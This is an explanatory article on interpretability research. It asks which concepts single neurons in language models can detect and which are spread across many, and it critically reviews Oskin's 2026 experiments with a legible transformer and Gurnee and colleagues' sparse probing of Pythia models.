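# Which Concepts a Single Neuron Can Detect in a Neural Network, and Which Are Spread over Many

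## What does it mean for one neuron to detect a concept?

An artificial neural network is a long chain of arithmetic whose constants have been adjusted by training until the output is useful. The intermediate results are lists of numbers, and a neuron is, roughly, one number in such a list. Some neurons have an obvious meaning. For example, one may be large whenever the network reads a line break and close to zero otherwise, so a person could tell from that number alone when a line break had occurred. Other properties of text, such as where a clause ends or which task a prompt sets, seem impossible to tell from any single number, but can be told from a suitable weighted sum of many. The difference matters to researchers in interpretability, the field that tries to work out how trained networks compute, because one number is much easier to monitor or change than a pattern over thousands.

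In *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers*, Oskin (2026) found that one small language model represented properties visible in the characters of a single piece of text on single units, while it spread clause and sentence boundaries over many. Whether the same division holds in other models depends partly on what "detect" and "spread" mean, and people use both words loosely.

### Inside a language model

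A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and predicts the next one. Nearly all current language models are transformers. At each token position, a transformer keeps a vector called the residual stream, which has several hundred numbers in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one. The vector starts as a code for the token. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result back to it. This makes the stream a communication channel between layers, as *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it.

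Attention layers alternate with feed-forward layers (also called MLP layers). Attention layers move information between positions by reading from the stream at one token and writing to the stream at another. Feed-forward layers act on each position separately, so a feed-forward neuron can use information about the surrounding words only if attention has already copied it into the neuron's input vector. The neuron doesn't need this information to detect a surface feature, meaning a property determined by the token's own characters, such as being a digit, but does need it to detect cross-token structure, such as a clause boundary or the length of the current line.

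For neuron *i* in a feed-forward layer the computation is

*aᵢ* = σ(**wᵢ** · **x** + *bᵢ*)

Here **x** is the (rescaled) residual stream vector at that position, **wᵢ** is a list of learned weights, *bᵢ* is a learned constant, and σ is a nonlinear function. The simplest common choice of σ is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero; GELU is similar but smoother. The layer then adds *aᵢ***vᵢ** to the stream, where **vᵢ** is a second learned vector. So **wᵢ** and *bᵢ* determine what makes the neuron fire, and **vᵢ** determines what it adds to the stream when it does. "Neuron" will mean the number *aᵢ*, taken just after σ. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) measures neurons at the same point. "Unit" also covers the modified neurons of specially built models. A feed-forward layer typically has four times as many neurons as the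 stream has dimensions, so a model with a 768-dimensional stream has 3,072 neurons in each layer.

### Why single neurons are candidates for meaning

The residual stream is also a list of numbers, but there is a good argument that its individual coordinates should not have meanings of their own. Every layer reads from the stream and writes to it through a matrix. If we rotate the whole stream and build the reverse rotation into every matrix that reads from it, the model computes the same function with entirely different coordinates. Whether coordinate 412 means "plural" would therefore depend on which of these equally good descriptions of the model we used.

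In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) applied the rotation to a trained model whose normalisation step they had modified to allow it. The loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token, barely changed from its baseline of about 3.02 nats.

Feed-forward neurons do not allow this, because σ acts on each number separately. For example, ReLU turns the pair (1, −1) into (1, 0). If we first rotate the pair by 45 degrees, it becomes (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1). The results differ, so the choice of axes matters. Researchers say that neurons form a privileged basis because the architecture singles out their directions, which gives some reason to expect training to align meanings with them.

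In practice, the argument about the stream does not hold exactly. In a 200-million-parameter model, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah found that 20 to 60 of the 1,280 stream coordinates in a typical layer reached extreme values, which would be very unlikely if the choice of axes were arbitrary. They ruled out two explanations and provisionally attributed the effect to Adam, the standard training algorithm, which rescales the update to each weight separately. A follow-up post, *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, explains that rotating a network's parameters before training and undoing the rotation afterwards changes the resulting model under Adam but not under plain gradient descent. The extreme coordinates are a side effect of training. Elhage and his co-authors also trained models that could not use them, and those models performed just as well.

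The number of components needed to explain a behavior depends heavily on where in the network they are measured. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) searched Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, for the smallest set of components that accounts for subject-verb agreement, such as continuing "The parents" with "are" and "The parent" with "is". They tested each set by holding everything outside it at its average value and checking whether the model still preferred the right verb. Sets of neurons measured just after the nonlinearity were about 100 times smaller than sets of coordinates from the same layers' outputs, where the axes are arbitrary. With a better method of ranking components, about 200 neurons were nearly enough to preserve the preference.

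A given neuron may not mean anything. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) treats a privileged basis as a minimal condition for asking what a neuron means, and adds that features often don't line up with that basis. Many researchers have therefore moved from studying neurons to studying features that a second network learns from the original network's activations. These features score as more interpretable on standard tests, although *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) describes many features of one kind as "neurons in disguise".

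### Distributed, polysemantic, superposed

A concept is localised when it can be detected from one unit about as well as from the whole layer. It is distributed when it can be detected only from a combination of units, not from any one of them alone. Both words describe a concept in relation to a set of units. "Polysemantic" describes a neuron that responds to several unrelated things, and "superposition" describes a whole representation that holds more features than it has dimensions. People probably confuse these terms because they often appear together.

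A layer can have distributed concepts and polysemantic neurons without superposition. Suppose a layer uses two numbers to record whether a token is a digit and whether it has a capital letter. It could write digit as (1, 0) and capital as (0, 1), so that each concept has its own number. If we turn the axes by 45 degrees, digit becomes (0.71, 0.71) and capital becomes (−0.71, 0.71). Both concepts are now distributed, and both numbers are polysemantic, since each responds to digits and to capitals. But there are only two features in two dimensions, so there is no superposition, and a weighted sum recovers either concept exactly. Olah (2023), in *Distributed Representations*, calls this a trivial sense of "distributed", because the geometry has not changed.

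With a third feature, the directions can't all be at right angles in a plane, but they can be 120 degrees apart. When only the first feature is present, at strength 1, reading along the second direction gives −0.5, which a ReLU can discard. When the first and second are both present at strength 1, each reads as 0.5. Superposition causes this interference, which is small on average as long as features seldom occur together.

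The post *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* gives an example of rotation in a network of four neurons trained to multiply two numbers, *x* and *y*. A natural solution uses the identity *xy* = ¼[(*x* + *y*)² − (*x* − *y*)²], with neurons that respond to the sum and to the difference. Somebody who varied *x* and *y* one at a time would find neurons that respond to either and call them polysemantic, even though the problem has only two dimensions and nothing is in superposition. The post treats polysemanticity as an observation and superposition as one hypothesis about its cause, though it allows that superposition probably explains much of what people see. The evidence for polysemanticity itself is solid enough. When GPT-4 wrote short explanations for the roughly 307,000 neurons in GPT-2, the explanation captured more than half of the variation in a neuron's activity for only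 5,203 of them.

A concept can also be distributed over neurons that each have a clear meaning. Olah borrows an example from the neuroscientist Simon Thorpe, in which a network has one neuron for each combination of colour and shape, such as red circle, red square or blue circle. No single neuron represents red, but a weighted sum of the neurons for red shapes detects it without error. Olah thinks that such a network has no "red" feature, but that a researcher who looked for one would still find it.

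### Reading a unit, needing it, naming it

Olah's example separates two questions that discussions of "the neuron for X" tend to merge: whether a concept can be read from the activations, and whether the network uses it in that form. A third question is whether anyone can describe in words what the neuron does. Each question needs its own kind of evidence, and answering yes to one leaves the others mostly open.

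Researchers test whether a concept can be read from a neuron by labeling tokens, recording the neuron's activations, and measuring how well those activations correlate with the labels. Testing whether the model needs the neuron requires an intervention. Researchers ablate the neuron, replacing its output with zero or its average value, and measure how much worse the model predicts. Ablation can miss a neuron's contribution, because if ten neurons carry the same signal, removing any one of them may not noticeably worsen the predictions.

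A neuron can be described by what it responds to or by what it writes into the residual stream. It is legible when a person can correctly state what it responds to. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) set a fairly strict standard for such a statement. It should approximate the function from input to activation, so it should tell us which inputs don't activate the neuron as well as which do. "Animals" is a poor description of a neuron that fires only for pets, even though every input that activates it is an animal. A common way to describe what a neuron writes is the logit lens, which projects the written vector onto the model's output vocabulary and lists the words it promotes.

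In Oskin's model, the three did not coincide. One unit identified line breaks perfectly on held-out text. Zeroing any single unit of the same type typically left the loss almost unchanged, yet zeroing all of them across the model raised it by 0.65 nats. Of the bounded signals feeding his feed-forward units, 78% switched decisively on and off with context, but only 38.7% led to an output that the logit lens could match to a recognisable category of words. That figure rose to 65.3% when he also counted matches from a lens with a learned correction for each layer, so some of the gap was due to the logit lens's limitations.

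Conversely, the multiplication network could hardly work without any one of its four neurons, but none of them detects *x* or *y*.

### Probes and scores

Researchers usually test whether a concept can be read from neurons with a probe, a simple classifier trained on activations to predict a labelled property. An ordinary probe can use every neuron in a layer, so its success shows only that the information is somewhere in that layer. Gurnee and colleagues restrict the probe to *k* neurons, making it a k-sparse probe. Setting *k* = 1 tests whether a single neuron suffices, and raising *k* shows how many neurons are needed before accuracy levels off. Choosing the neurons is difficult because a layer of 3,072 contains about 4.7 million pairs and 4.8 billion triples. Researchers therefore usually shortlist neurons first, for instance by how much their average activation differs between examples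 with and without the property. For small *k*, Gurnee and colleagues could also find the provably best subset of the shortlisted neurons.

A probe shows only that a neuron distinguishes a concept from the negative examples in the dataset. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of looking for a neuron that detects politicians. If the dataset contains only people's names, some of them politicians', a neuron for politics in general will also distinguish the politicians from the others. If the negative examples are random tokens, so will a neuron for people in general.

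Once a threshold turns activations into yes-or-no answers, there are two ways of being wrong. Precision is the share of firings that are correct, and recall is the share of the concept's occurrences that the unit catches. The F1 score combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

High recall with low precision suggests that the neuron is polysemantic or detects a broader concept than the label. High precision with low recall suggests that it detects a narrower concept, such as French nouns when the label is French.

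AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not require choosing a threshold. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Suppose a unit's activations are 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.4 on four digits, and 0.6, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 on four other tokens. Of the 16 pairs of a digit and a non-digit, the digit scores higher in all but one (0.4 against 0.6), so the AUC is 15/16, or 0.94. The F1 score for the same activations depends on the threshold. It is 0.86 with a threshold of 0.65 and 0.89 with a threshold of 0.35.

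AUC also takes no account of how common the concept is, and this can mislead badly. Take a token type that makes up 1% of text, and a unit that fires on 95% of its occurrences and on 5% of everything else. In 10,000 tokens:

| | Unit fires | Unit silent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token type present | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Token type absent | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |

Of 590 firings, 95 are correct, or about 16%, and the F1 score is 0.28. But the AUC is 0.95 if the unit is simply on or off, with ties counted as half, and about 0.99 if the activations in the two groups follow bell curves of equal width. If the token type made up half the text, the same unit would be right 95% of the time it fired. *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* (Saito and Rehmsmeier, 2015) shows the same effect with a weaker classifier, whose precision falls from 0.6 to 0.33 when positives go from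 half of the sample to a quarter, while its hit and false-alarm rates stay the same.

Oikarinen and colleagues used this weakness to test the scores. They took units with a known best label, deleted half of the label's positive cases or added as many false ones, and checked whether each score fell. F1 fell for more than 93% of units in both cases. AUC failed the test whichever way round they computed it. With the unit's activation predicting the label, as in the examples above, AUC fell after the deletions for only 53% of units.

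AUC is still useful for comparing one unit with a whole layer on the same concept and the same text, since the concept is equally rare in both cases. But a high AUC is weak evidence that a unit responds to only one thing. If line breaks made up 1% of the text, and a unit fired on every line break and equally strongly on just as many other tokens, half of its firings would be wrong, yet its AUC would be 0.995.

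## What happened when surface features and abstract structure were compared in one model?

In July 2026, Oskin looked for five surface features in one deep layer of a small language model, and compared the best single unit for each feature with the best weighted sum of all the units of the same type. On these features, single units did about as well as the weighted sums. He then used a different method to measure how many independent directions the units need to function, and examined what some of the directions respond to. Among the directions that no single unit matched, the clearest responded to clause and sentence boundaries. Oskin bases his division between localised and distributed concepts on this contrast.

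The measurements are informative, but they support a weaker conclusion than he draws, mostly because of the change of method halfway through.

### Units that compute AND and AND NOT

The model is a transformer with 125 million parameters, 12 layers (numbered 0 to 11) and a 768-dimensional residual stream, about the size of the smallest GPT-2. Oskin trained one copy of it, for one pass through a corpus of web text. Its feed-forward layers are unusual. An ordinary neuron computes one weighted sum of the stream, whereas Oskin's design computes two and squeezes each into the range from 0 to 1:

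*A* = σ(**w₁** · **x**) and *B* = σ(**w₂** · **x**), where σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + *e*⁻ᶻ)

*A* and *B* are called operands. Each represents the degree to which some property holds at the current token, and the layer combines them in two ways:

*A* AND *B* = *A* × *B*

*A* AND NOT *B* = *A* × (1 − *B*)

Suppose *A* detects quotations and *B* detects headings. If *A* = 0.9 and *B* = 0.8 on some token, then *A* AND *B* is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, and *A* AND NOT *B* is 0.9 × (1 − 0.8) = 0.18. When *A* and *B* are both 0 or 1, these products match ordinary logic.

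The layer multiplies each product by its own learned vector and adds the results to the stream. Each pair of operands therefore has two vectors for reading and two for writing, while an ordinary neuron has one of each. So a layer with the usual number of weights fits 1,536 pairs instead of 3,072 neurons. Oskin ran both halves of the experiment on the *A* AND *B* products, which he calls intersection units. A layer's intersection units make up its intersection block.

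Oskin (2026) first tried this design in June, in *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer*, using it for a quarter of each feed-forward layer and ordinary neurons for the rest. Training broke down when he used it for more than half of the layer. In the July model, he let each unit learn its own mixture of the logical product and an ordinary GELU neuron. The average weight on the logical part was 0.81 and the lowest was about 0.20, so "*A* AND *B*" describes a typical unit only approximately.

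He also trained the operands to behave like switches. One penalty is proportional to *v*(1 − *v*) for each operand value *v*, so it is largest at 0.5 and zero at 0 and 1. A second penalty discourages units from being on too often, and a third keeps them from becoming constant. He treated attention similarly. Oskin (2026), in *Legible-by-Construction*, had already shown that when the values attention moves between tokens were limited to the same range and given similar penalties, 44 to 62% of them became clean switches that depend on context.

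The training pushed units towards being clean detectors, so finding a clean newline detector among them is weak evidence about ordinary networks. A concept that still spread over many units would be more interesting, because we couldn't attribute the spread to units being unable to switch cleanly.

It is less clear how much logic the deep units perform. In the June model, *B* stayed near 0.5 in every layer above layer 0 and carried little information. *A* AND *B* is then about half of *A*, so the unit works like an ordinary neuron with a bounded output. Oskin found fewer than ten units in that model that clearly used both operands, nearly all of them in layer 0. The July penalties push *B* away from 0.5, so the July model may differ.

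### Five surface features at layer 10

Oskin labelled tokens with five categories: newlines, digits, punctuation, word-initial pieces (tokens that begin a word, unlike "ing", which continues one) and capitalised words. For each category he computed the AUC of the best single intersection unit on held-out text, and that of the best weighted sum of the whole block. A unit counted as a digit detector whether it switched on or off for digits. He reported the results for layer 10, the second-to-last layer, which is a fairly demanding place to look for surface features because he had found the most spreading there in his other measurements.

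| Surface feature | Best single unit | Whole block | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newline | 1.00 | 0.97 | +0.03 |
| Digit | 0.97 | 0.94 | +0.03 |
| Punctuation | 0.86 | 0.91 | −0.05 |
| Word-initial piece | 0.81 | 0.87 | −0.06 |
| Capitalised word | 0.75 | 0.82 | −0.07 |

There is a good case that single units detect newlines and digits. Oskin extends the claim to all five features because a single unit always comes within a few points of the block, but a unit can do that without detecting the feature well. The best unit for capitalised words scores 0.75, so it misranks a quarter of pairs, too many to call it a capital-letter detector. The gap between unit and block also looks larger when expressed in errors. For punctuation, the single unit misranks 14% of pairs and the block 9%; for capitals, the figures are 25% and 18%. Using the whole block removes about a third of the errors in each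 of the last three rows.

In the first two rows, newlines and digits, the single unit beats the weighted sum of the block it belongs to. A weighted sum can give all its weight to one unit, so the best possible sum can't be worse than the best unit. Oskin's fitting procedure must therefore have missed better sums, perhaps by overfitting the training text or by optimising something other than AUC. It fell at least three points short on these two features and may have fallen short on the others too. If so, the block's true advantage over a single unit on those features is larger than the table shows, which would weaken the case for localisation where it is already weak.

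All five categories depend only on the token's own characters, so a lookup table with one entry per vocabulary item would score 1.00 on every row. The block scores only 0.82 on capitals. Unless the fitting procedure is to blame, much of the information about capital letters can't be read from these units at layer 10 by a weighted sum, so neither "localised" nor "distributed" describes the feature well. By that point the network is mostly working on predicting the next token, and it may have little use for the capitals of the current one.

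The ranking of the five features suggests another explanation, which is that the scores may depend more on how uniform a category is than on whether it is visible in the token's characters. A newline is one or two entries in the vocabulary. Digits and punctuation marks are more varied, and word-initial pieces and capitalised words include thousands of tokens with little in common except their spelling. "The" and "Nintendo" both start with a capital, but very different text follows them, so representing them differently would help a layer predict text. Five categories are too few to separate these explanations.

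The scores also don't show what else each unit responds to, especially for a category as rare as newlines. In other work, on the attention version of the design, Oskin still found polysemantic units that switch cleanly and whose meaning depends on the particular text, which gives some reason for caution.

### Removing a block and adding part of it back

The other half of the experiment starts from two ablation results. Ablating one intersection unit had a median effect of about zero, but ablating all of them raised the loss by 0.65 nats, which nearly doubles the model's perplexity (the effective number of tokens it is choosing between). So the units do something important together that none of them does alone.

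Two arrangements would produce this result. The layer might contain many copies of a few operators, so that the remaining copies compensate for any one we remove. Or each operator might be a pattern over many units, with each unit contributing only a little. Ablating single units can't distinguish between these arrangements, so Oskin measured rank instead.

His procedure works on one layer at a time. For each token in a sample of text, the layer's intersection block adds a vector of 768 numbers to the residual stream. Stacking these vectors gives a table with one row per token. Oskin removed the block's contribution and measured how much the loss rose. He then added back an approximation of the table in which every row is a combination of the same *r* directions, and measured the loss again. As *r* increases, the approximation improves and the loss returns towards its original value. The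 share restored is

(*L*(removed) − *L*(*r*)) / (*L*(removed) − *L*(intact))

For example, if the loss is 3.00 nats with the block intact, 3.10 with it removed and 3.005 with four directions added back, then the four directions reverse 0.095 of the 0.10 nat increase in loss, or 95%.

Copies and patterns give different results on this test. Suppose 180 units always fire together. Each may write a different vector to the stream, but their shared activation only scales the sum of those vectors, so one direction reproduces the combined output of all 180. If the units instead take part in many different patterns, the approximation needs many directions. The result doesn't depend on which axes we use to describe the stream.

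At layer 0, four directions restored 95% of the effect. Oskin estimates that each operator there exists in roughly 180 copies, and for each operator he could find a unit whose activation correlated with it above 0.9. At layers 9 and 10, restoring the loss took about 256 directions, a third of the available dimensions. The deep operators he examined each drew on 15 to 40 units, and the best single unit for each had a correlation of only 0.4 to 0.7, so it accounted for 16 to 49% of the operator's variance. Between these layers, the number of directions needed rose steadily with depth, while the estimated number of copies per operator fell from 183 to 14.

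If each of the 256 directions drew on at least 15 units, they would need at least 3,840 units to avoid sharing any, but the block has only 1,536. Many units would therefore have to contribute to several operators, making them polysemantic with respect to the operators even if every operand switched cleanly.

Oskin removed the block by setting its output to zero, which may partly explain why layer 0 looked simple. The product of two numbers between 0 and 1 is never negative, so the block's average output isn't zero, and zeroing it removes a constant vector that later layers rely on. One direction is enough to restore that vector. In the June model the average product was 0.13 at layer 0 and 0.04 or less in the deeper layers listed, so this would matter most in the layer where four directions sufficed. Replacing the block with its average output would remove the problem. In *Through the Looking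 Glass*, a September follow-up, Oskin (2026) points out that the choice of replacement matters little when removing a few components from an intact model, but a great deal when testing whether a small set is enough, as when adding a few directions back to an empty block.

### The loudest direction did little of the work

Oskin also found that the most active directions were not the most important. At every layer, a single direction accounted for 74 to 90% of the variance in the block's activations, and one unit reproduced it perfectly. At layer 10, adding back this direction alone restored only 3.7% of the loss.

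The mismatch is easier to appreciate with a standard measure of effective dimension, the participation ratio:

PR = (Σ λᵢ)² / Σ λᵢ²

Here λᵢ is the variance along the *i*th direction. PR equals 10 if ten directions have equal variance and the others have none. If one direction holds 74% of the variance, PR can't exceed 1/0.74², or about 1.8. By this measure, the block therefore has fewer than two dimensions at every layer, but the predictions depend on about 256 dimensions at layer 10.

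This is a practical problem for anyone who looks for important units by finding the most active ones. Oskin did this at first and found only the loud direction, which he could not interpret. He doesn't establish what it is for. The follow-up offers a possible explanation. In an ordinary model of the same size, a fixed linear map of the incoming stream accounts for about three quarters of what a typical layer adds, regardless of what the model is about to predict. Much of a layer's output may therefore be routine processing that is only weakly connected to any particular token. But adding the loud direction to an otherwise empty block is only one way to test it. Removing it from an intact block could still do harm if the quieter directions depend on it.

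The figure of 256 is an upper bound on how many directions the predictions need. Oskin apparently added directions in order of variance, since the approximation with *r* = 1 consisted of the highest-variance direction. If the loss depended on only 20 directions, but these ranked between 200th and 256th by variance, the procedure would have to add back about 200 irrelevant directions before it restored most of the loss, and would give a rank of about 256. Ordering the directions by their effect on the loss could well give a much smaller number, because Oskin found that variance and importance diverge in the deep layers.

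### The clause-boundary operator

Oskin connects the rank experiment to abstract concepts by trying to interpret the deep directions that no single unit reproduces. He reports that they respond to abstract structure involving several tokens. The clearest one fires at clause and sentence boundaries, on words such as "But", "If" and "When" and on the punctuation around reported speech. It draws on 21 units and has a small but real effect on the loss.

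It also has no obvious translation into words. When Oskin projected the vectors these operators write onto the model's vocabulary, the result was spread almost evenly over all tokens. He takes this as a sign that the model distributes concepts it has no token for. But vectors often fail to decode in ordinary networks too. In *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, Oskin (2026) measured the angle between what each layer writes and the model's final prediction in five ordinary models of the same size. Feed-forward layers stayed at about 85 degrees through most of the network and reached about 55 degrees only at the output. A vector at nearly 90 degrees to the vocabulary directions will look like noise when projected onto them, whether it encodes a clause boundary or a digit. The feed-forward layers had started to turn toward the prediction by layers 9 and 10, so the comparison is not exact, but failure to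 decode to a token is only weak evidence that a concept is abstract.

A more basic difficulty is that Oskin tested the surface features and the abstract operators differently. He defined the surface features with labels and measured how well units predicted them. He found the abstract operators by decomposing the block's output, measured how well single units correlated with them, and interpreted them afterwards. He did not label clause boundaries and compute the best single unit's AUC for them, nor did he report how well the newline unit correlates with the newline label.

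The choice of score alone could produce the contrast, because the same unit could count as evidence for either side. The imaginary unit described earlier has an AUC of 0.995 for newlines, although half of its firings are wrong. That is higher than the 0.97 that Oskin got from the whole block, so newlines are localised by the first test. But the unit's activation correlates with the newline label at only 0.70, which by the second test is at the top of the range that Oskin describes as having no single-unit match.

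Oskin's method of finding the directions also matters. A decomposition by variance finds independent directions with as much variance as possible, whether or not they keep concepts separate. If two units each detect a different concept, fire independently and have equal variance, the decomposition can return their sum and difference just as well as the units themselves. Each unit then correlates with the sum at 1/√2, or 0.71. With six such units mixed equally, the correlation is 1/√6, or 0.41. Mixing two to six perfectly localised concepts would therefore give Oskin's range of 0.4 to 0.7. This probably isn't the whole explanation, since the clause-boundary operator draws on 21 units and seems to have a coherent meaning. But it is normal for this type of analysis to produce directions that no single unit reproduces, so we would want to know how often random directions with the same variance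 look equally spread out. Oskin uses matched controls of this sort elsewhere, and warns in the paper on ordinary models that angles near 90 degrees in high-dimensional spaces are easy to over-interpret without a control.

Comparing the operator only with intersection units could also miss a match. An intersection unit computes *A* × *B* and its paired AND NOT unit computes *A* × (1 − *B*), so the two add up to *A*. If *A* detected clause boundaries perfectly and *B* varied for unrelated reasons, the intersection unit would be a noisy clause-boundary detector, and the rest of the signal would be in the AND NOT unit, outside the block that Oskin decomposed. The concept would appear to need several units even though *A* alone detected it.

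### Is a clause boundary more than a list of words?

Even if the operator is distributed, it may not be very abstract. "But", "If" and "When" are particular tokens, and when capitalized they usually begin a sentence. Quotation marks and commas are also surface features. A lookup table that scored each token by how often it occurs at a clause boundary would probably do quite well without using any other token. Oskin reports no such baseline, so we can't tell how much of the operator's activity depends on context.

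Tokens that play different roles in different contexts are the informative test cases. A comma can end a clause or separate two items in a list, and "that" can introduce a clause ("she said that he left") or point at something ("that house"). An operator that represents clause structure should distinguish these uses, which a list of words can't do. A fair version of the experiment would use a parser to label clause boundaries, then compare a lookup table, the best single unit and the whole block on the same held-out text. If the table did about as well as the block, the operator would be a surface feature spread over many units, which would count against Oskin's division. If the block did much better than both the table and the best unit, that would be the result he describes.

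The comparison between shallow and deep layers doesn't settle the matter either, because several things change with depth. At layer 0, the feed-forward units have little access to other tokens. In a later model built entirely from the same type of unit, Oskin found that the current token still accounted for about 93% of the variance in the units' input at that layer. Deep layers have far more context, so they can compute different things, but representations there are also broader in general. In the five ordinary models, the participation ratio of the residual stream fell to about 10 in the middle layers and rose to 70 or more at the last one. Some increase in rank towards the output would therefore be unsurprising whatever the concepts.

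Surface features and abstract structure can be hard to separate. In the June models, one readable unit in layer 0 responded to sentence and line boundaries, a concept related to the one that was spread over 21 units in July. The June unit was probably detecting newlines and full stops, which are visible in the token itself. Whether "sentence boundary" is a surface feature or an abstract one depends on which boundaries we include.

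The other example involves units with a built-in memory, which Oskin added to some of the June models. Each had a detector *M* and kept a decaying record of it:

*E*ₜ = max(*M*ₜ, γ*E*ₜ₋₁)

Here *t* is the position in the text and γ is a learned number between 0 and 1. The typical unit's γ halved its record about every 1.5 tokens. One unit averaged 0.55 to 0.64 on "more" and "less" but only 0.05 on "than", and the vector it wrote made "than" more likely. Others connected "neither" with "nor", and passive participles such as "made" with "by". Each of these units handled a grammatical relation between tokens by itself, though only by responding to a small set of words and keeping a brief record of them. This suggests that a single unit can handle a relation between tokens when it has a direct way of carrying information forward. The architecture supplied that memory, so the result may not hold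 for ordinary neurons.

### Does the model need its newline unit?

Although newlines can be read from one unit, later layers may not read them from that unit. Removing any one unit barely changed the loss, but this doesn't settle whether they do.

An average can hide a substantial effect on rare tokens. If newlines make up 1% of tokens, and removing the newline unit raises the loss on each by 0.1 nats, the average loss rises by only 0.001 nats. Oskin's median would not show an effect like that, so we would have to measure the loss on newlines separately.

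Zeroing an intersection unit also removes only half of a pair. The September follow-up rewrites the design in a way that makes this clear:

*A* × [**v₂** + *B* × (**v₁** − **v₂**)]

Here **v₁** is the vector that *A* AND *B* writes, and **v₂** is the vector that *A* AND NOT *B* writes. *A* determines how much the pair writes, and *B* determines which of the two vectors the output resembles. If we zero the first product, the pair still writes **v₂** whenever *A* is on and *B* isn't fully on.

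Other components also make up for some of what we remove. When Oskin removed the largest contributors to a prediction in an ordinary model, the predicted token's score fell by only 42 to 50% of the sum of their contributions, because the remaining components computed something different once the others were gone. Still, in the later model built from AND and AND NOT units, removing the top contributors could change a confident prediction in 84% of cases, and in those cases removing a median of five well-chosen components was enough. Those components included attention channels as well as feed-forward units.

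Removing a direction is a better test than removing a unit. In the June model, Oskin examined a layer-0 unit that separated common function words from content words. Ablating the unit changed the loss by less than 0.001 nats. He then subtracted the direction associated with the unit from the whole layer's output, which removed the signal from every unit that carried it. This raised the loss 148 times as much as removing a random direction of the same size. For the sentence-boundary unit, the ratio was 228. So the model used both features but hardly depended on either unit. If the newline unit in the July model is similar, a person can detect newlines from that one unit even though the network represents them across several. The unit would still be useful for monitoring, but switching it off would do little to stop the model from using newline information.

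### One copy of an unusual model

All the July results come from a single training run. Different random starting points can produce noticeably different networks, so we can't tell from one run whether the 21-unit operator or the perfect newline unit would appear again. The September model makes this easier to check, since all eight copies that Oskin trained with different seeds reached normal quality.

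Model quality also needs checking, because a worse model can look easier to interpret. In September, Oskin trained eight ordinary models and measured how well each unit's weights identified the tokens that activate it. The three models that failed to reach normal quality scored higher on this measure than all five that succeeded. The July model had not failed in this way, and Oskin describes its quality as equal to a conventional model's. But its accuracy on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, was 0.232, below the range of 0.248 to 0.274 for the five successful ordinary models. The difference is small and may be unrelated to how the model represents newlines.

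The training pressure on the units is a bigger obstacle to generalising. Oskin suggests that a conventional network plausibly organises its concepts the same way, and his measurements would work on one. But he trained the July operands towards 0 and 1, which ordinary training doesn't do to neurons. An ordinary network might represent digits or newlines less cleanly on single neurons, or just as cleanly because these features are common and useful.

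## Do ordinary language models have neurons for digits, capitals and punctuation?

Researchers ran most of the direct tests of single neurons in ordinary language models in 2023 and 2024. They found thousands of neurons that each respond to one word, but weaker evidence of neurons for a whole class of tokens, such as all capitalized tokens. The closest work since 2025 has been about grammar, and it suggests that some neurons separate punctuation or numerals from other text, partly through negative values that earlier studies tended to ignore.

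### Eleven properties of spelling

In 2023, Gurnee and colleagues applied their k-sparse probes to seven models of the Pythia family, which the research group EleutherAI trained on the same text in the same order. The smallest has 70 million parameters and 12,288 neurons, and the largest has 6.9 billion parameters and 524,288 neurons. Eleven of the hundred-odd properties they looked for depend only on a token's characters:

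- Letters: the token starts with a capital, contains a capital, consists of capitals, or consists of lower-case letters with no space in front.
- Digits: the token contains a digit, or consists of digits.
- Spaces: the token starts with a space, contains whitespace, or consists of whitespace.
- Other characters: the token is not alphanumeric, or is not ASCII (the basic English character set).

The nearest category to punctuation is "not alphanumeric", which also takes in symbols such as + and %. Simple pattern-matching rules supplied the labels.

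For each property, the researchers trained a probe on one neuron in every layer and kept the layer that scored best on held-out text. They charted the results for individual properties but tabulated only an average over all the models and properties, and the eleven properties are a small part of that average. On average, the best single neuron had an F1 score of about 0.83, eight well-chosen neurons reached about 0.9, and one random neuron scored 0.57.

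The random score looks high partly because guessing alone gives an F1 above zero. In the plain-text data, 26% of examples were positive on average, so a probe that labelled every example positive would have a precision of 0.26, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.41. But eight random neurons reached 0.76, well above guessing. Much of the information is therefore available throughout the layer, even when one neuron captures most of it.

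F1 scores are also hard to compare between properties, because F1 falls as a property gets rarer. A digit neuron and a leading-space neuron could be equally selective and still get very different scores.

### Why a larger model might lose its capitals neuron

Gurnee and colleagues found that, for some of the simplest plain-text properties, the smallest models came closest to having a dedicated neuron, even though larger models have more neurons to choose from. The largest Pythia model has 43 times as many as the smallest.

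Their explanation is that neurons split as models grow. A small model may have room only for a general neuron that fires on tokens in capitals. But people use capitals for abbreviations, constants in Python programs, and shouting on the internet. Different text follows in each case, so a larger model can predict better with a separate neuron for each.

A one-neuron probe would then do worse on the larger model. Suppose half of all-capitals tokens belong to abbreviations, 30% to constants and 20% to shouting, and the model has a perfect neuron for each use. The best single neuron for "all capitals" is the abbreviation neuron, which has a precision of 1 but a recall of 0.5, so its F1 is 0.67, compared with 1 for the three neurons together.

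Gurnee and colleagues offer this as a possibility and do not identify the three neurons. It should be fairly easy to check. If the capitals neuron has split, the new neurons should fire on different tokens, each with high precision and low recall. If polysemantic neurons represent the property together instead, several should fire on the same token, and each should also fire on unrelated things. Gurnee and colleagues also suggest testing whether a sum of a few neurons in a larger model predicts the activity of one neuron in a smaller model.

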